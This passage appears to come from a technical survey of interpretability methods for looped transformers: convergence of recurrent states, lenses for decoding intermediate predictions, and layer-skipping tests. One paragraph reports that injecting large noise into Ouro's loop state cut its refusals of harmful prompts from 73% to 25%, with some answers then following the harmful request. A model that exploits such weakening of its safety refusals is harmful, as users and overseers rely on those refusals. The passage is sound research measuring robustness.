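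Training also affects whether the state settles. Huang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters at exactly five loops, then ran them for 64 loops. Perplexity rose from 20.6 to 26.1 with re-reading and from 39.9 to 9,349 without it, but the model without re-reading also had a frozen prelude, so re-reading may not explain the whole difference. When the team sent the training signal back through only the last two loops of the re-reading model, perplexity rose only from 22.3 to 22.7. This method trains the last loops to predict well from whatever state reaches them, which favors states that another loop doesn't change. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a similar method, which may have helped its state settle.

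### Three models settle and Ouro drifts

The 128-loop runs in which Huginn settled and Ouro drifted were part of a comparison of four models by Blayney and colleagues, who ran each model on 256 GSM8K problems with their worked solutions. For every layer in the repeated block, they measured the distance between its state at each loop and its state at loop 128.

| Model | Loops in training | Prompt enters | Settles | ρ(A) |
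| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | mean 32 | at every loop | yes | 0.24, but see below |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | at every loop | yes | 0.48 |
| Parcae 770M | mean 8 | at every loop | yes | below 1 by design |
| Ouro 1.4B | 4 | once | no | formula does not apply |

All three re-read loops settled quickly. Ouro's state kept drifting, even though the steps between successive loops became small. Looking only at step sizes could have made Ouro seem settled too. But the test ran for 128 loops, 32 times Ouro's normal depth of four, so the drift is little evidence about whether the first four loops are useful.

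Two other retrofitted models, TinyLlama and OLMo-2, had spectral radii of 0.45 and 0.52, which are consistent with the linear theory. Huginn's 0.24 is harder to interpret because Huginn normalizes its residual stream (rescales the vector's length as it passes through the layers), which the linear formula assumes a model doesn't do. Ouro also normalizes its stream after each loop.

Blayney and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out what makes the state settle. In untrained 12-layer models with random weights, re-reading the prompt produced stable states under most normalization schemes, and no scheme was stable without it. Ouro's scheme was unstable even with re-reading, so the lack of re-reading may not be the only reason Ouro drifts. The team then trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with 1 to 16 loops, replacing the matrix A with a single number so they could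 set the spectral radius directly. With a radius of 1, the state kept growing in longer runs and perplexity rose, while with a radius of 0.25, the state's length and the perplexity both stayed steady. This second experiment is better evidence that stability matters than the comparison among the four models, which differ in many other ways.

### A settled loop can still contain large changes

A repeated block usually has several layers, and each can have its own fixed point. Suppose the first layer adds 5 to the state and the second halves the result. A state that enters the loop as 5 becomes 10 and then 5 again. The state is the same after every loop, but each layer still changes it by 5. Blayney and colleagues prove that, in general, if the whole block returns the state it received, each layer's output also repeats from loop to loop. So an investigator should compare each layer's output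 with the same layer's output one loop earlier. Comparing neighboring layers would show large changes even in a fully settled model.

*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* found that the similarity between Ouro's current state and its final state drops sharply at the start of each loop, then recovers within the loop. Every loop has to end in a state that the output matrix can decode, and the next loop's early layers seem to move the state away from that form.

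Blayney and colleagues found that attention repeats as well. They gave each layer a mixing score from 0 to 1, which is higher when attention spreads more evenly over earlier tokens. In ordinary transformers, this score rises and falls in a characteristic pattern from the first layer to the last. Retrofitted Llama and Parcae repeat roughly the whole pattern in every loop, if you include the prelude before the loop and the coda after it. The correlation with an ordinary model's pattern was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's result to its repeated normalization.

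This suggests that, in the first two models at least, the layers seem to repeat their first-loop roles in the second loop rather than act like the second half of a deeper network. Repeating a role may still improve the result. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained to answer science questions from Huginn's states rose substantially over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off.

A few tokens never reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some of Huginn's states circle or move steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues estimate that this happens to about 0.02% of tokens on GSM8K without a system prompt, and 0.14% with a long persona prompt. They chose the detection thresholds by eye, but such tokens remained rare at other settings.

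### Slow convergence or chaos

Distances and similarities can't fully explain Ouro's drift. The state might be converging very slowly, or nearby states might be moving apart. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* separates these cases by measuring what happens to tiny disturbances. If a disturbance has length d₀ at the start and dₜ after t loops, its average growth rate is

λ = (1/t) ln(dₜ / d₀)

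The long-run value of λ is called a Lyapunov exponent. A negative exponent means disturbances die out, and zero means they persist at about the same size. A positive exponent means nearly identical states move apart, which is the usual sign of chaos. Disturbances to a large state can shrink in some directions and grow in others, so the analysis computes a spectrum of exponents.

Huginn converged in every direction, and measurements at eight points in its training showed that it became stable early and stayed stable. Ouro 1.4B was mildly chaotic, which rules out the slow-convergence explanation over the loops measured. In both models, some layers strongly expand disturbances and others compress them, and the two effects nearly cancel. In Ouro, this cancellation is spread over 25 sublayers. In Huginn, nearly all of it happens between the matrix that brings in the prompt and the first core layer,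 so re-reading the prompt seems to stabilize Huginn only because these two parts are in balance.

Mild chaos may matter little in normal use. For example, if the exponent were 0.05, a disturbance would grow by 22% over four loops but about 600-fold over 128.

### Tokens settle at different depths

An average over tokens can hide large differences between them. Huang and colleagues built a 100-million-parameter model to Huginn's design and trained it with an average of five loops. Nearly every token met their 2% threshold within 32 loops, but at very different depths. Some later tokens settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and its convergence depth was only 0.14. The median depth was 7 loops, compared with 11 for a similar model trained with an average of 25 loops. The depths may be different in the full-sized Huginn.

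Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, found the same unevenness in another small re-read loop, trained with about eight loops on average. Logan counted a token as still moving if the KL divergence between its successive predictions was above 0.001. The median token had stopped by about loop 6. The share still moving was 33% at loop 7, 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16. Whitespace settled earliest and content words latest. Rules that halt each token separately exploit these differences.

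Logan used the measurements to explain why a model's loss stopped falling. The loss fell from 3.80 at one loop to 3.20 at eight and stayed there up to 32 loops. The later loops might have been changing the state without improving the prediction, or the computation might have finished. The average KL divergence fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.00054 at loop 8 and 0.0000085 at loop 16, and the state also changed less from one loop to the next. Logan concludes that the computation had finished, which fits both measurements. But this was a single training run, and the result would not carry over to a model such as Ouro, whose state keeps drifting.

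### How the numbers mislead

A state vector can appear to settle simply because it is getting longer. Suppose every loop adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the current state. When the state has length 10, this turns it by 45 degrees, and the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.71. Once the state has grown to length 100, the same addition turns it by less than 6 degrees, and the similarity is 0.995. The relative step also falls, from 100% to 10%. Of these measures, only the absolute step, which stays at 10, shows that each loop still adds as much as before.

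Blayney and colleagues found high cosine similarity in their untrained models that had no re-reading and no normalization of the residual stream. It was high because the state's norm had grown so large that each new contribution barely changed its direction. They call this an illusion of convergence.

Kolokolov (2026) takes a different view of similar behavior in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*. In many transformers, every layer normalizes the state before using it, and so does the output matrix. They respond only to the state's direction, so Kolokolov argues that a state whose direction has settled has converged in the sense that matters. The two views are compatible if "settled" applies to the full vector in one case and to its direction in the other. The relative step combines both kinds of change:

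(relative step)² = (g − 1)² + 2g(1 − c)

Here g is the new length divided by the old length, and c is the cosine similarity. Kolokolov trained small models that repeat each layer separately. In one model that always used two loops in training, the state grew by about 9% per loop when the model ran for more loops. By loop 6, c was about 0.997, but the relative step was still 12%. A 2% threshold on the relative step would never trigger in this model, because growth alone produces a step of about 9%.

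The settled direction would also have been misleading, because the model's loss rose from 2.92 at two loops to 3.75 at six, averaged over two training runs. Each change in direction was small, but together they moved the state towards a point that the output matrix had never been trained to decode. When Kolokolov varied the loop count between two and four in training, the direction also settled, and by loop 8 the loss was only 0.04 above its best value. A settled direction is therefore a much more reliable sign of a stable prediction in models trained at several depths.

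The opposite mistake is to assume that every change in the state is useful. In Labovich's theory, the state can move while the output stays fixed, and some of Ouro's drift could be of this kind. Ouro's multiple-choice scores fall slightly beyond four loops, so at least some of the later change affects the output, but distances between states can't show how much.

### What a settled state shows

If a token's state has reached a fixed point and the earlier tokens it attends to have also stopped changing, further loops won't change it. If an earlier token is still changing, the token's state can stay the same for a few loops and then change again. This is one reason to require the state to change little in every later loop, as Huang and colleagues do. In practice, states get close to a fixed point without reaching it exactly, and when two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny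 change can still alter the top prediction.

A settled state doesn't show what happened in the loops before it. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this problem tail blindness. They trained 64 small looped transformers on two simple tasks with binary numbers until all of them were perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the models' accuracy ranged from zero to perfect, but it had no clear relation to the similarity between successive states.

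They also trained models to combine a list of permutations in order and give the running result at every position. When training allowed one loop per item, each loop extended the correct answers by one position, so such a model needs about 32 loops to finish a list of 32 items. If an investigator ran it for 60 loops and compared only the last few states, the loops would seem to do nothing, even though each of the first 32 had added a result that the next one needed.

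## Read the prediction part-way through

The distance between two states can't show whether the change affected the answer. To find out, an investigator has to decode the states into tokens and see when the model's top token stops changing. The result depends on the decoding method, the model's training and which tokens the investigator counts.

### Four ways to decode a state

The logit lens is the oldest method. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. In an ordinary transformer, the final state is the state after layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add to it. The logit lens leaves out those additions and sends the intermediate state h straight to the model's last normalization step and its output matrix W:

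logit lens(h) = W · Norm(h)

The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, for example, the top decoded token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. One reason may be that the later layers add much the same vector on every input, and the output matrix depends on that vector being there. Different layers can also represent the same information in different directions.

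The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = W · Norm(Ah + b)

Belrose and colleagues train A and b to match the model's final prediction, not the correct answer. This makes the decoded predictions much closer to the final ones, but it is a drawback when testing whether the model has finished, because the correction may do some of the later layers' computation. A tuned lens can therefore show an answer that the model could not yet have output. For this reason, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the logit lens to measure how close each state is to one from which the answer can be decoded directly.

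In looped models that have a coda, the coda lens sends the intermediate state through the coda and then the output matrix. At the end of a loop, this gives exactly what the model would output if it stopped there. Ouro has no coda, so the logit lens gives this output at the end of each of its loops.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, is based on influence. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each number in the final state would change if we slightly changed each number in the intermediate state. The lens averages these tables over many prompts, and over the current and later token positions, to get one matrix J for each layer:

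Jacobian lens(h) = W · Norm(Jh)

According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the result approximates the average of the model's upcoming outputs, so it can show a concept that the model is using but never writes. It is a straight-line approximation to a curved function, and Yan and colleagues found that its error grows with the number of layers between the state and the output, which is why it fails in early layers.

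| Lens | Preparation | What it is best for | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | none | checking whether the output matrix can already decode the answer | nonsense if the state isn't in the output format |
| Tuned | train a matrix and a vector per layer | predicting where the computation is heading | may show an answer too early |
| Coda | none | finding what a looped model would output after this loop | unreliable in the middle of a loop |
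| Jacobian | average over many prompts | finding concepts that influence later output | misses content that the model isn't currently using |

### Find the decision iteration

The decision iteration of a token is the first loop after which the model's top prediction never changes again. If aₜ is the top token after loop t, and T is the last loop, it is the smallest t for which

aₜ = aₜ₊₁ = … = a_T

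To find it:

1. Let the model write an answer with T loops per token, and save the state at the end of every loop.
2. Decode each state by the route that the model uses for its real output, which is the output matrix for Ouro and the coda for Huginn.
3. List the top token after each loop.
4. Start at the last loop and go back until the top token differs. The decision iteration is the loop after that one.

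Suppose a model with six loops writes "The total is 9 pears", and three of its tokens decode as follows:

| Token written | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Loop 5 | Loop 6 | Decision iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is | is | is | is | is | is | is | 1 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| pears | apples | apples | apples | apples | apples | pears | 6 |

The 9 first appears after loop 2, but the model returns to 14 before it settles on 9. The last row shows how the measure depends on the length of the run. If the run had ended after loop 5, the model would have written "apples", with a decision iteration of 1. The measure also does not show which fruit was correct, since it only compares each loop's prediction with the final loop's.

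### Opposite readings of the same state

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used the logit lens and the coda lens to look for intermediate results in Huginn, which applies 68 layers in a row when run with 16 loops. The questions were arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, and the prompts included an instruction to give only the final answer. If Huginn solved this problem in steps, 17 should become readable before 34.

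The two lenses gave opposite results. For one state at the end of a loop, the logit lens produced "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. One layer into the loop, the logit lens produced mostly digits, and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". The same pattern held across 100 sums, probably because the coda received only end-of-loop states in training. Anyone who applied only the logit lens to end-of-loop states would have concluded that they contained almost no numbers.

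To compare when the intermediate and final results appeared, the paper selected 67 sums that Huginn had solved and in which the two results were different single digits. It then tracked how high each digit ranked among the decoded tokens, using each lens on the layer where it worked best. Both digits rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. For most sums, this order reversed at around loop 6. The paper suggested that the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but did not test this.

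The intermediate result did not appear before the final answer, so this test gives little sign of stepwise work. But the test had little power to detect it. Huginn solved only 19% of the full set of 2,000 sums, so some of the 67 correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The paper used the rank of the word "the" as its baseline, but the rank of an unrelated digit would have been better, because Huginn may rank every digit highly once it is predicting a number.

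Huginn's scores on GSM8K show more clearly that its loops can't replace written reasoning. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was 3.11% with 4 loops, 4.78% with 16, 4.93% with 32 and 4.62% with 256. With a chain of thought and 64 loops, it was 24.87% under strict marking of the answer's format and 38.13% under flexible marking. The loops may still help Huginn choose each step when it writes out its reasoning.

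### Eight models, five tests

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) report the broadest study of this kind in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. They ran five tests on eight models: four versions of Ouro, Huginn, Parcae, a retrofitted OLMo-2 called Rec-OLMo, and LoopUS, a carry loop made from the ordinary model Qwen3-1.7B. The prompts included competition mathematics (MATH), word problems, arithmetic, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. They decoded every loop through the model's normal output route.

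| Model | Loops run | Layers applied by the end of loop 1, with any prelude and coda | Answer tokens decided at loop 1 | Loop by which 90% are decided | Accuracy on prompt tokens at first / best / last loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 24 | 80% | 2–5 | 53.4 / 60.5 / 58.0% |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 6 | 24 | 76% | 2–4 | 48.4 / 50.5 / 46.3% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 48 | 89% | 1–2 | 56.1 / 60.4 / 60.2% |
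| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 6 | 48 | 85% | 2–3 | 47.6 / 48.6 / 45.2% |
| LoopUS | 20 | 28 | 33% | 2 | 24.0 / 42.1 / 42.0% |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | 24 | 88% | 2–3 | 36.8 / 40.4 / 40.2% |
| Huginn | 16 | 8 | 33% | 8–11 | 45.4 / 62.2 / 62.0% |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 14 | 88% | 1–2 | 43.7 / 45.5 / 45.3% |

**Settling.** The team counted a token as settled if the last steps of its state were less than a quarter as long as the first. By this measure, nearly all tokens settled in the re-read loops and LoopUS, but only 10–19% did in Ouro 1.4B. Settling was a poor guide to the prediction. Huginn's state settled on at least 98% of tokens, but its top prediction changed about 1.5 times per token along the way, more than in any other model.

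In six of the eight models, 76–89% of answer tokens already had their final top prediction after the first loop. In those six models, 73–88% of the total change in the probabilities came after the top prediction had settled, mostly as a rise in that token's probability. LoopUS took two loops to settle most of its tokens, and Huginn was the only model whose top predictions settled gradually.

Halting gates fired well after the top token was decided. On average, Ouro's gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops later, and LoopUS's fired 16.6 loops later. Ouro's gate fired on average between loops 4.7 and 5.9, but Ouro was trained with four loops, so a gate with this threshold would seldom save any loops in normal use.

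**Accuracy by loop.** Answer tokens have no independent correct value, so the team measured accuracy on the prompt, where the next token is known. Base Ouro was most accurate at loop 3 or 4, and the two extra loops it wasn't trained to run lowered its accuracy. Huginn's accuracy rose 17 points, with 95% of that gain made by loops 8 to 10. For 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted the right token but the last loop didn't. A majority vote over the loops was never more accurate than the best single loop.

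The reasoning-tuned versions of Ouro did worst. From the first loop to the last, loss rose 5% in the smaller model and 22% in the larger one. In the smaller model, the loops changed 9.1% of predictions from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right. Olszowiec and colleagues say these models get worse with every iteration, but the smaller one was most accurate at loop 5 on two of the five datasets.

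In the forced-depth runs by Zhu and colleagues, the same models did far better on OlympiadBench with four loops than with one, so the later loops' worse predictions of the questions do not mean that looping harms reasoning. Predicting a question's wording is a different task from solving it, and fine-tuning on long solutions may have made the later loops better at solving questions and worse at predicting them.

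**Attention heads.** Each attention layer contains several heads, which pick out different information from the earlier text. If a head changed its role from loop to loop, the same weights could act as several different layers. To check this, the team described every head in the last looped layer with eight statistics, such as how far back it attends and how widely it spreads its attention. The heads mostly kept their roles. On a scale where 0 is a fixed role and 1 is no stable identity, the models ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, and about half of the movement was a shift shared by all heads. However, a head that keeps its role can still compute something new, because the state it operates on has changed.

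The team then added random noise to the state from which the loop starts. Ouro still gave normal answers when the noise was as large as the state. When the noise was twice as large as the state, Ouro 1.4B refused 25% of the safety prompts, down from 73%. The team read the 73 answers in which a refusal had disappeared, and 12 of them followed the harmful request. Most of the others misread the question or began reasoning without reaching an answer. When the noise was four times as large as the state, every carry loop wrote broken or unrelated text.

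The re-read loops kept their normal rates of refusals and broken answers even with noise 50 times as large as the state. Much of the difference between them and the carry loops comes from where the noise enters. In a carry loop, the noise damages the only copy of the prompt, while in a re-read loop it only changes a starting state that was already random. The result shows that a re-read model needs its early loops to replace the random starting state, but it provides little evidence about the later loops.

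### Why the first loop decides so much

Loop counts alone are a poor way to compare these models, because the first pass takes 48 layers in Ouro 2.6B and 24 in Parcae but only 8 in Huginn. Six of the models seem to need only one loop for most of their work, while Huginn's predictions are not settled for 90% of tokens until loops 8 to 11. Huginn has applied 36 to 48 layers by then, so its predictions do not settle especially late when counted in layers.

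Training also affects when a prediction becomes readable. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared Ouro 2.6B and Huginn with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model. Ouro's training scored a prediction after every loop, and its states are readable exactly at those points. At loop ends, the logit lens's top token matched, 64–71% of the time, the token the model went on to write, compared with 1–7% in the middle of a loop. One layer before the end of the last loop, agreement with the final prediction was down to 71%.

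Huginn's states were weakly readable at every depth, with a match of 15–25% throughout the loops and 63% after the coda. Wang and Reid think this is because Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so the output matrix had to work with states from many depths. In the middle layers of Qwen, which had neither kind of training, the match never exceeded 9%. An early decision in Ouro therefore partly reflects a training objective that rewarded early guesses. An ordinary model could do the same computation at the same depth without the logit lens showing any answer.

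How early predictions settle also depends on which tokens are measured. The answer tokens in the study by Olszowiec and colleagues are the models' own most likely outputs, which tend to be easy for them to predict. On prompt tokens, which people wrote, the six models whose predictions settle early had only 61–77% of them settled by the first loop.

### Easy tokens and hard ones

Most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict, but a few wrong ones can ruin it. For Ouro 1.4B Thinking on MATH, 83% of tokens are final after one loop, so later loops change about 170 tokens in a 1,000-token solution. Some of these changes will be harmless, such as "so" becoming "therefore", but others may correct a digit. The model's near-zero score on OlympiadBench with one loop is therefore compatible with most tokens being final that early.

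Averaging over tokens may also explain why problem difficulty made so little difference. The number of changes in the top token differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels of MATH in every model. The only exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where it rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers went from one digit to three. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that the loops use their depth in the same way on easy and hard problems. This is true on average, but a harder problem may just need a longer solution, with a few more difficult tokens among many easy ones.

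Wang and Reid looked at single difficult tokens in Ouro and found that some do take longer:

- For the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top token from the end of loop 1.
- For the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the Jacobian lens found boots and shoes in loop 1, and "Italy" from loop 2 onwards.
- For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable from loop 2, but the full answer did not settle until loop 4.

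These few chosen prompts show that an average near loop 1 can hide tokens that use every loop, but they can't show how common such tokens are. A better test would report decision iterations separately for digits, names and other tokens that the answer depends on. An investigator could also replace one of these tokens with the loop-1 prediction and let the full model continue. If the final answer stays correct, the later loops' change to that token didn't matter.

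A decision iteration also doesn't show that the model could have stopped there. Olszowiec and colleagues ran all the loops for every token, so each decision drew on earlier tokens that had been fully processed. With early stopping, later tokens would have drawn on less processed states, and the team did not test how much harm that would do.

### Fixed answers and moving scores

In both Ouro and Huginn, the loops after a decision do more than copy the answer forward. Wang and Reid replaced a concept that Ouro was using, such as one country with another. The answer changed to match in 38% of trials when they did this in all of loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when they did it in loop 2 alone. In the failed trials, the later loops had recomputed the original answer.

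Experiments on Huginn weakened, removed or replaced the embedded prompt in the last four of 16 loops. When the prompt was at a quarter of its normal strength or less, none of eight prompts kept its original answer. When the prompt was replaced, the answer changed to fit the new one. Huginn seems to recompute its answer from the prompt at every loop, even after the answer is readable. The loops after that point could still be idle in the sense used here, despite this computation, because stopping before them might give the same output.

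Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, work out how scores can keep moving without changing the answer. Suppose A is the leading option in a multiple-choice question. It stays ahead of a rival B as long as B gains less ground than it needs:

(change in B's score) − (change in A's score) < (A's score now) − (B's score now)

In this invented example, the scores are logarithms of probabilities:

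| Option | Score part-way | Change by the last loop | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | −3.5 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| C | −6.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| D | −7.0 | +2.0 | −5.0 |

A leads by only 0.5 part-way through. C's score then rises by 4, but A still wins. Much of the change in scores is a rise that all four options share, which can't change their order. B, which was second, falls further behind A, and C starts too far behind to catch up.

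Luo and Yu measured how much this matters in finished runs of Huginn and Ouro 1.4B. They subtracted the rise shared by all options, then looked for the earliest loop at which the size of the remaining changes guaranteed the final answer. When they also accounted for which options gained and how far behind those options were, this loop came earlier by 22.5–34.4% of the total depth. The calculation uses the scores from the end of the run, so it explains why answers hold but can't be used to decide when to stop a run.

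They also checked whether each answer was correct, separately from whether it matched the last loop's answer. Between loops 4 and 32, Huginn changed its answer on 61 of 128 MMLU questions: 24 went from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another. On ARC-Challenge, it changed 101 of 128 answers, but the number correct fell by only four. Its final score there was 27 out of 128, about what guessing would give, so most of those changes were probably noise.

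The scoring method can also change the results. On 32 ARC questions, Luo and Yu read Huginn's answer either from the probability of the option's letter or from the probability of the option's full text in a prompt that did not list the options. Intermediate answers differed from the final one 34% of the time with letters and 6% with full text. The two methods agreed on the final answer for only 10 of the 32 questions. A decision iteration therefore depends on both the model and the question format. Numerical precision can matter too. In 74 of 992 loop updates on MMLU, Huginn's four scores all changed by exactly the same amount, but this never happened when the researchers repeated the runs with more precise arithmetic.

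### When a step can't be decoded

A lens can miss a step that the model takes. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. For example, the step may be spread over several tokens' states, or it may be a concept with no single word. When Wang and Reid first fitted a Jacobian lens from all of Ouro's layers to its final state, the lens produced only punctuation through the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, "Italy" and other concepts appeared from loop 2. In Huginn, a lens was reliable only for the one or two loops before the state they had fitted it to.

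The Jacobian lens also gives almost no weight to what a model is storing but not yet using, because the lens is built from influence on the output. Better fitting can't fix this. When models were asked to remember lists of words, the lens recovered an average of only 2.4 words from Ouro, while a different analysis of the same states recovered 4.9. Wang and Reid, who ran the test, conclude that these numbers measure how much the method can recover, not how much the model can remember.

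Sometimes the investigator decodes the wrong token's state. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations through an invented network of entities, and rewarded only the final answer. In a re-read design, the logit lens decoded the next entity in the chain at the answer position after each loop, with 100% accuracy. In a carry design, the intermediate entities appeared at the positions of the relation words instead, and moved along the prompt over successive loops. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* decoded only the last token's state in Huginn, so it would have missed intermediate results held at earlier positions.

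Liang and colleagues then tested whether the carry model used what they had decoded. They took the state at the fifth position from a run with a different starting entity and put it into the original run. In 73.4% of cases, the final answer changed to the one that followed from the new entity. This is much stronger evidence of step-by-step computation than a readable token, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the logit lens is only correlational.

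A step may also be missing from the decoded predictions because the model never computes it. Liang and colleagues found that on some of their tasks, the models used shortcuts in the task's structure to reach correct answers without representing every intermediate state. Huginn may do the same with its short sums, or it may keep the intermediate results somewhere that neither lens could decode. Decoding more positions would narrow this down, but an investigator has to change or remove a step to find out whether the answer depends on it.

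## Skip, repeat or damage steps

Decoding a state shows what information it contains, but the model may never use that information. A stronger test changes one step of the computation and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The prompt and weights stay the same, so any difference from the normal output comes from the change. The test works on both looped and ordinary transformers, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary ones.

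### How to change a step

The investigator first runs the prompt normally and saves the residual stream at every layer. The second run repeats the prompt with one of these changes:

- Skip a layer. Pass the layer's input straight to the next layer, for every token.
- Skip a layer only for earlier tokens. Choose a position in the text, skip the layer up to that position, and measure only the tokens after it. Those tokens still go through every layer, so they can change only if they use something that the skipped layer computed for an earlier token.
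- Erase a token's state. At one layer, replace the state of one token with the average state for that layer. If the answer stays the same, the model has already copied what it needs from that token, or it never needed it.
- Swap in a state from a different prompt. If the answer changes to fit the other prompt, the model was using what the state contained.
- Repeat a block. Send the output of a few layers back through the same layers before going on.

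Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how far the effect of a skipped layer spreads. Let hₗ be the residual stream as it enters layer l. The layer's contribution is what it adds to the stream:

cₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

If c̄ₗ is the same layer's contribution when an earlier layer is skipped, the relative change is

‖cₗ − c̄ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖

For example, suppose a three-layer model has a state of two numbers, which starts at (1, 1), and the investigator skips layer 1.

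| Layer | Contribution in the normal run | Contribution with layer 1 skipped | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (3, 0) | none | – |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (4, 0) | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 |

Layer 2 builds on layer 1, but layer 3 doesn't. The final state changes from (8, 6) to (5, 3). Part of this change comes from layer 2's different response, and the rest is the missing (3, 0). A layer can therefore affect the output even if no later layer responds to it, because its contribution stays in the stream up to the output matrix.

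Csordás and colleagues took the largest relative change over all tokens and prompts, rather than the average, because the model might need some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires deep computation.

### Late layers refine the next token

Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten random GSM8K problems. They repeated the main tests on the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and on three Qwen 3 models.

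In the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio of the length of each layer's contribution to the length of the residual stream was fairly steady in the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Until about the middle, many layers partly cancelled what was already in the stream, while later layers mostly reinforced it. The fall in the ratio is weak evidence by itself, because the stream also gets longer with depth.

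The skipping experiments are more informative. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer. When the team skipped layers only for earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Under the logit lens, the model's intermediate prediction started to resemble its final one at about the depth where these effects faded.

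These late layers still contribute, because removing one changes the prediction for the current token. Each seems to refine that prediction independently, without producing intermediate results that later layers or tokens use. However, the experiment measured how much the output probabilities changed, which doesn't show how often the top token changed.

If extra layers allowed new kinds of computation, a deep model should have states that a shallow model can't reproduce. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's state. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This is plausible, but they tested only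 one pair of models. Even the best map can also fail to predict part of the larger model's state, and that part could contain new computation.

Qwen 3 32B is one exception to this pattern, because it used all its layers rather than concentrating its computation in the first half. Its early layers seemed to collect information separately until around layer 40, where the model began to combine information from earlier tokens. Late layers still had little effect on future tokens. In a regression over 132 open models, deeper models scored higher even after controlling for width, so the extra layers seem to help, though they may be inefficient.

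### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues summarized how late the important layers are in a depth score:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later layers or on the output, measured only on future tokens. Four layers with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a depth score of 2, while effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) uses the version based on output probabilities to study models that gain layers during training.

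If a model used more layers for harder problems, the score should rise with difficulty. It did not rise across the five difficulty levels of MATH or with the number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions require several linked facts. Erasing tokens gave a similar result. In an arithmetic example, all the numbers stopped mattering around the middle of the network. If the model worked through the steps in order, it should need the later numbers for longer. The two-hop example was less clear.

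These results come from only 20 examples per difficulty level. The MATH levels may also be a poor measure of the depth a problem needs, since a harder problem may need a longer solution rather than more depth per token. Csordás and colleagues also don't explain how the models solve harder problems without using more layers.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) applied the same methods to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the point where the model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. Effective depth, as a share of all layers, changed little with model size or between sentence completion, grade-school math and competition math. It also didn't increase in models trained to write long chains of thought, which suggests that those models gain mainly from writing more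 rather than from using more layers for each token.

But their estimate of effective depth depends heavily on how they locate that point. For Qwen 2.5 32B on GSM8K, effective depth was 73% of the network by the direction of the contributions, 91% by KL divergence and 94% by overlap in the top five tokens. For a 1.5B reasoning model on the same problems, the three values were 61%, 7% and 86%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable, so a modest effect of difficulty could easily go undetected.

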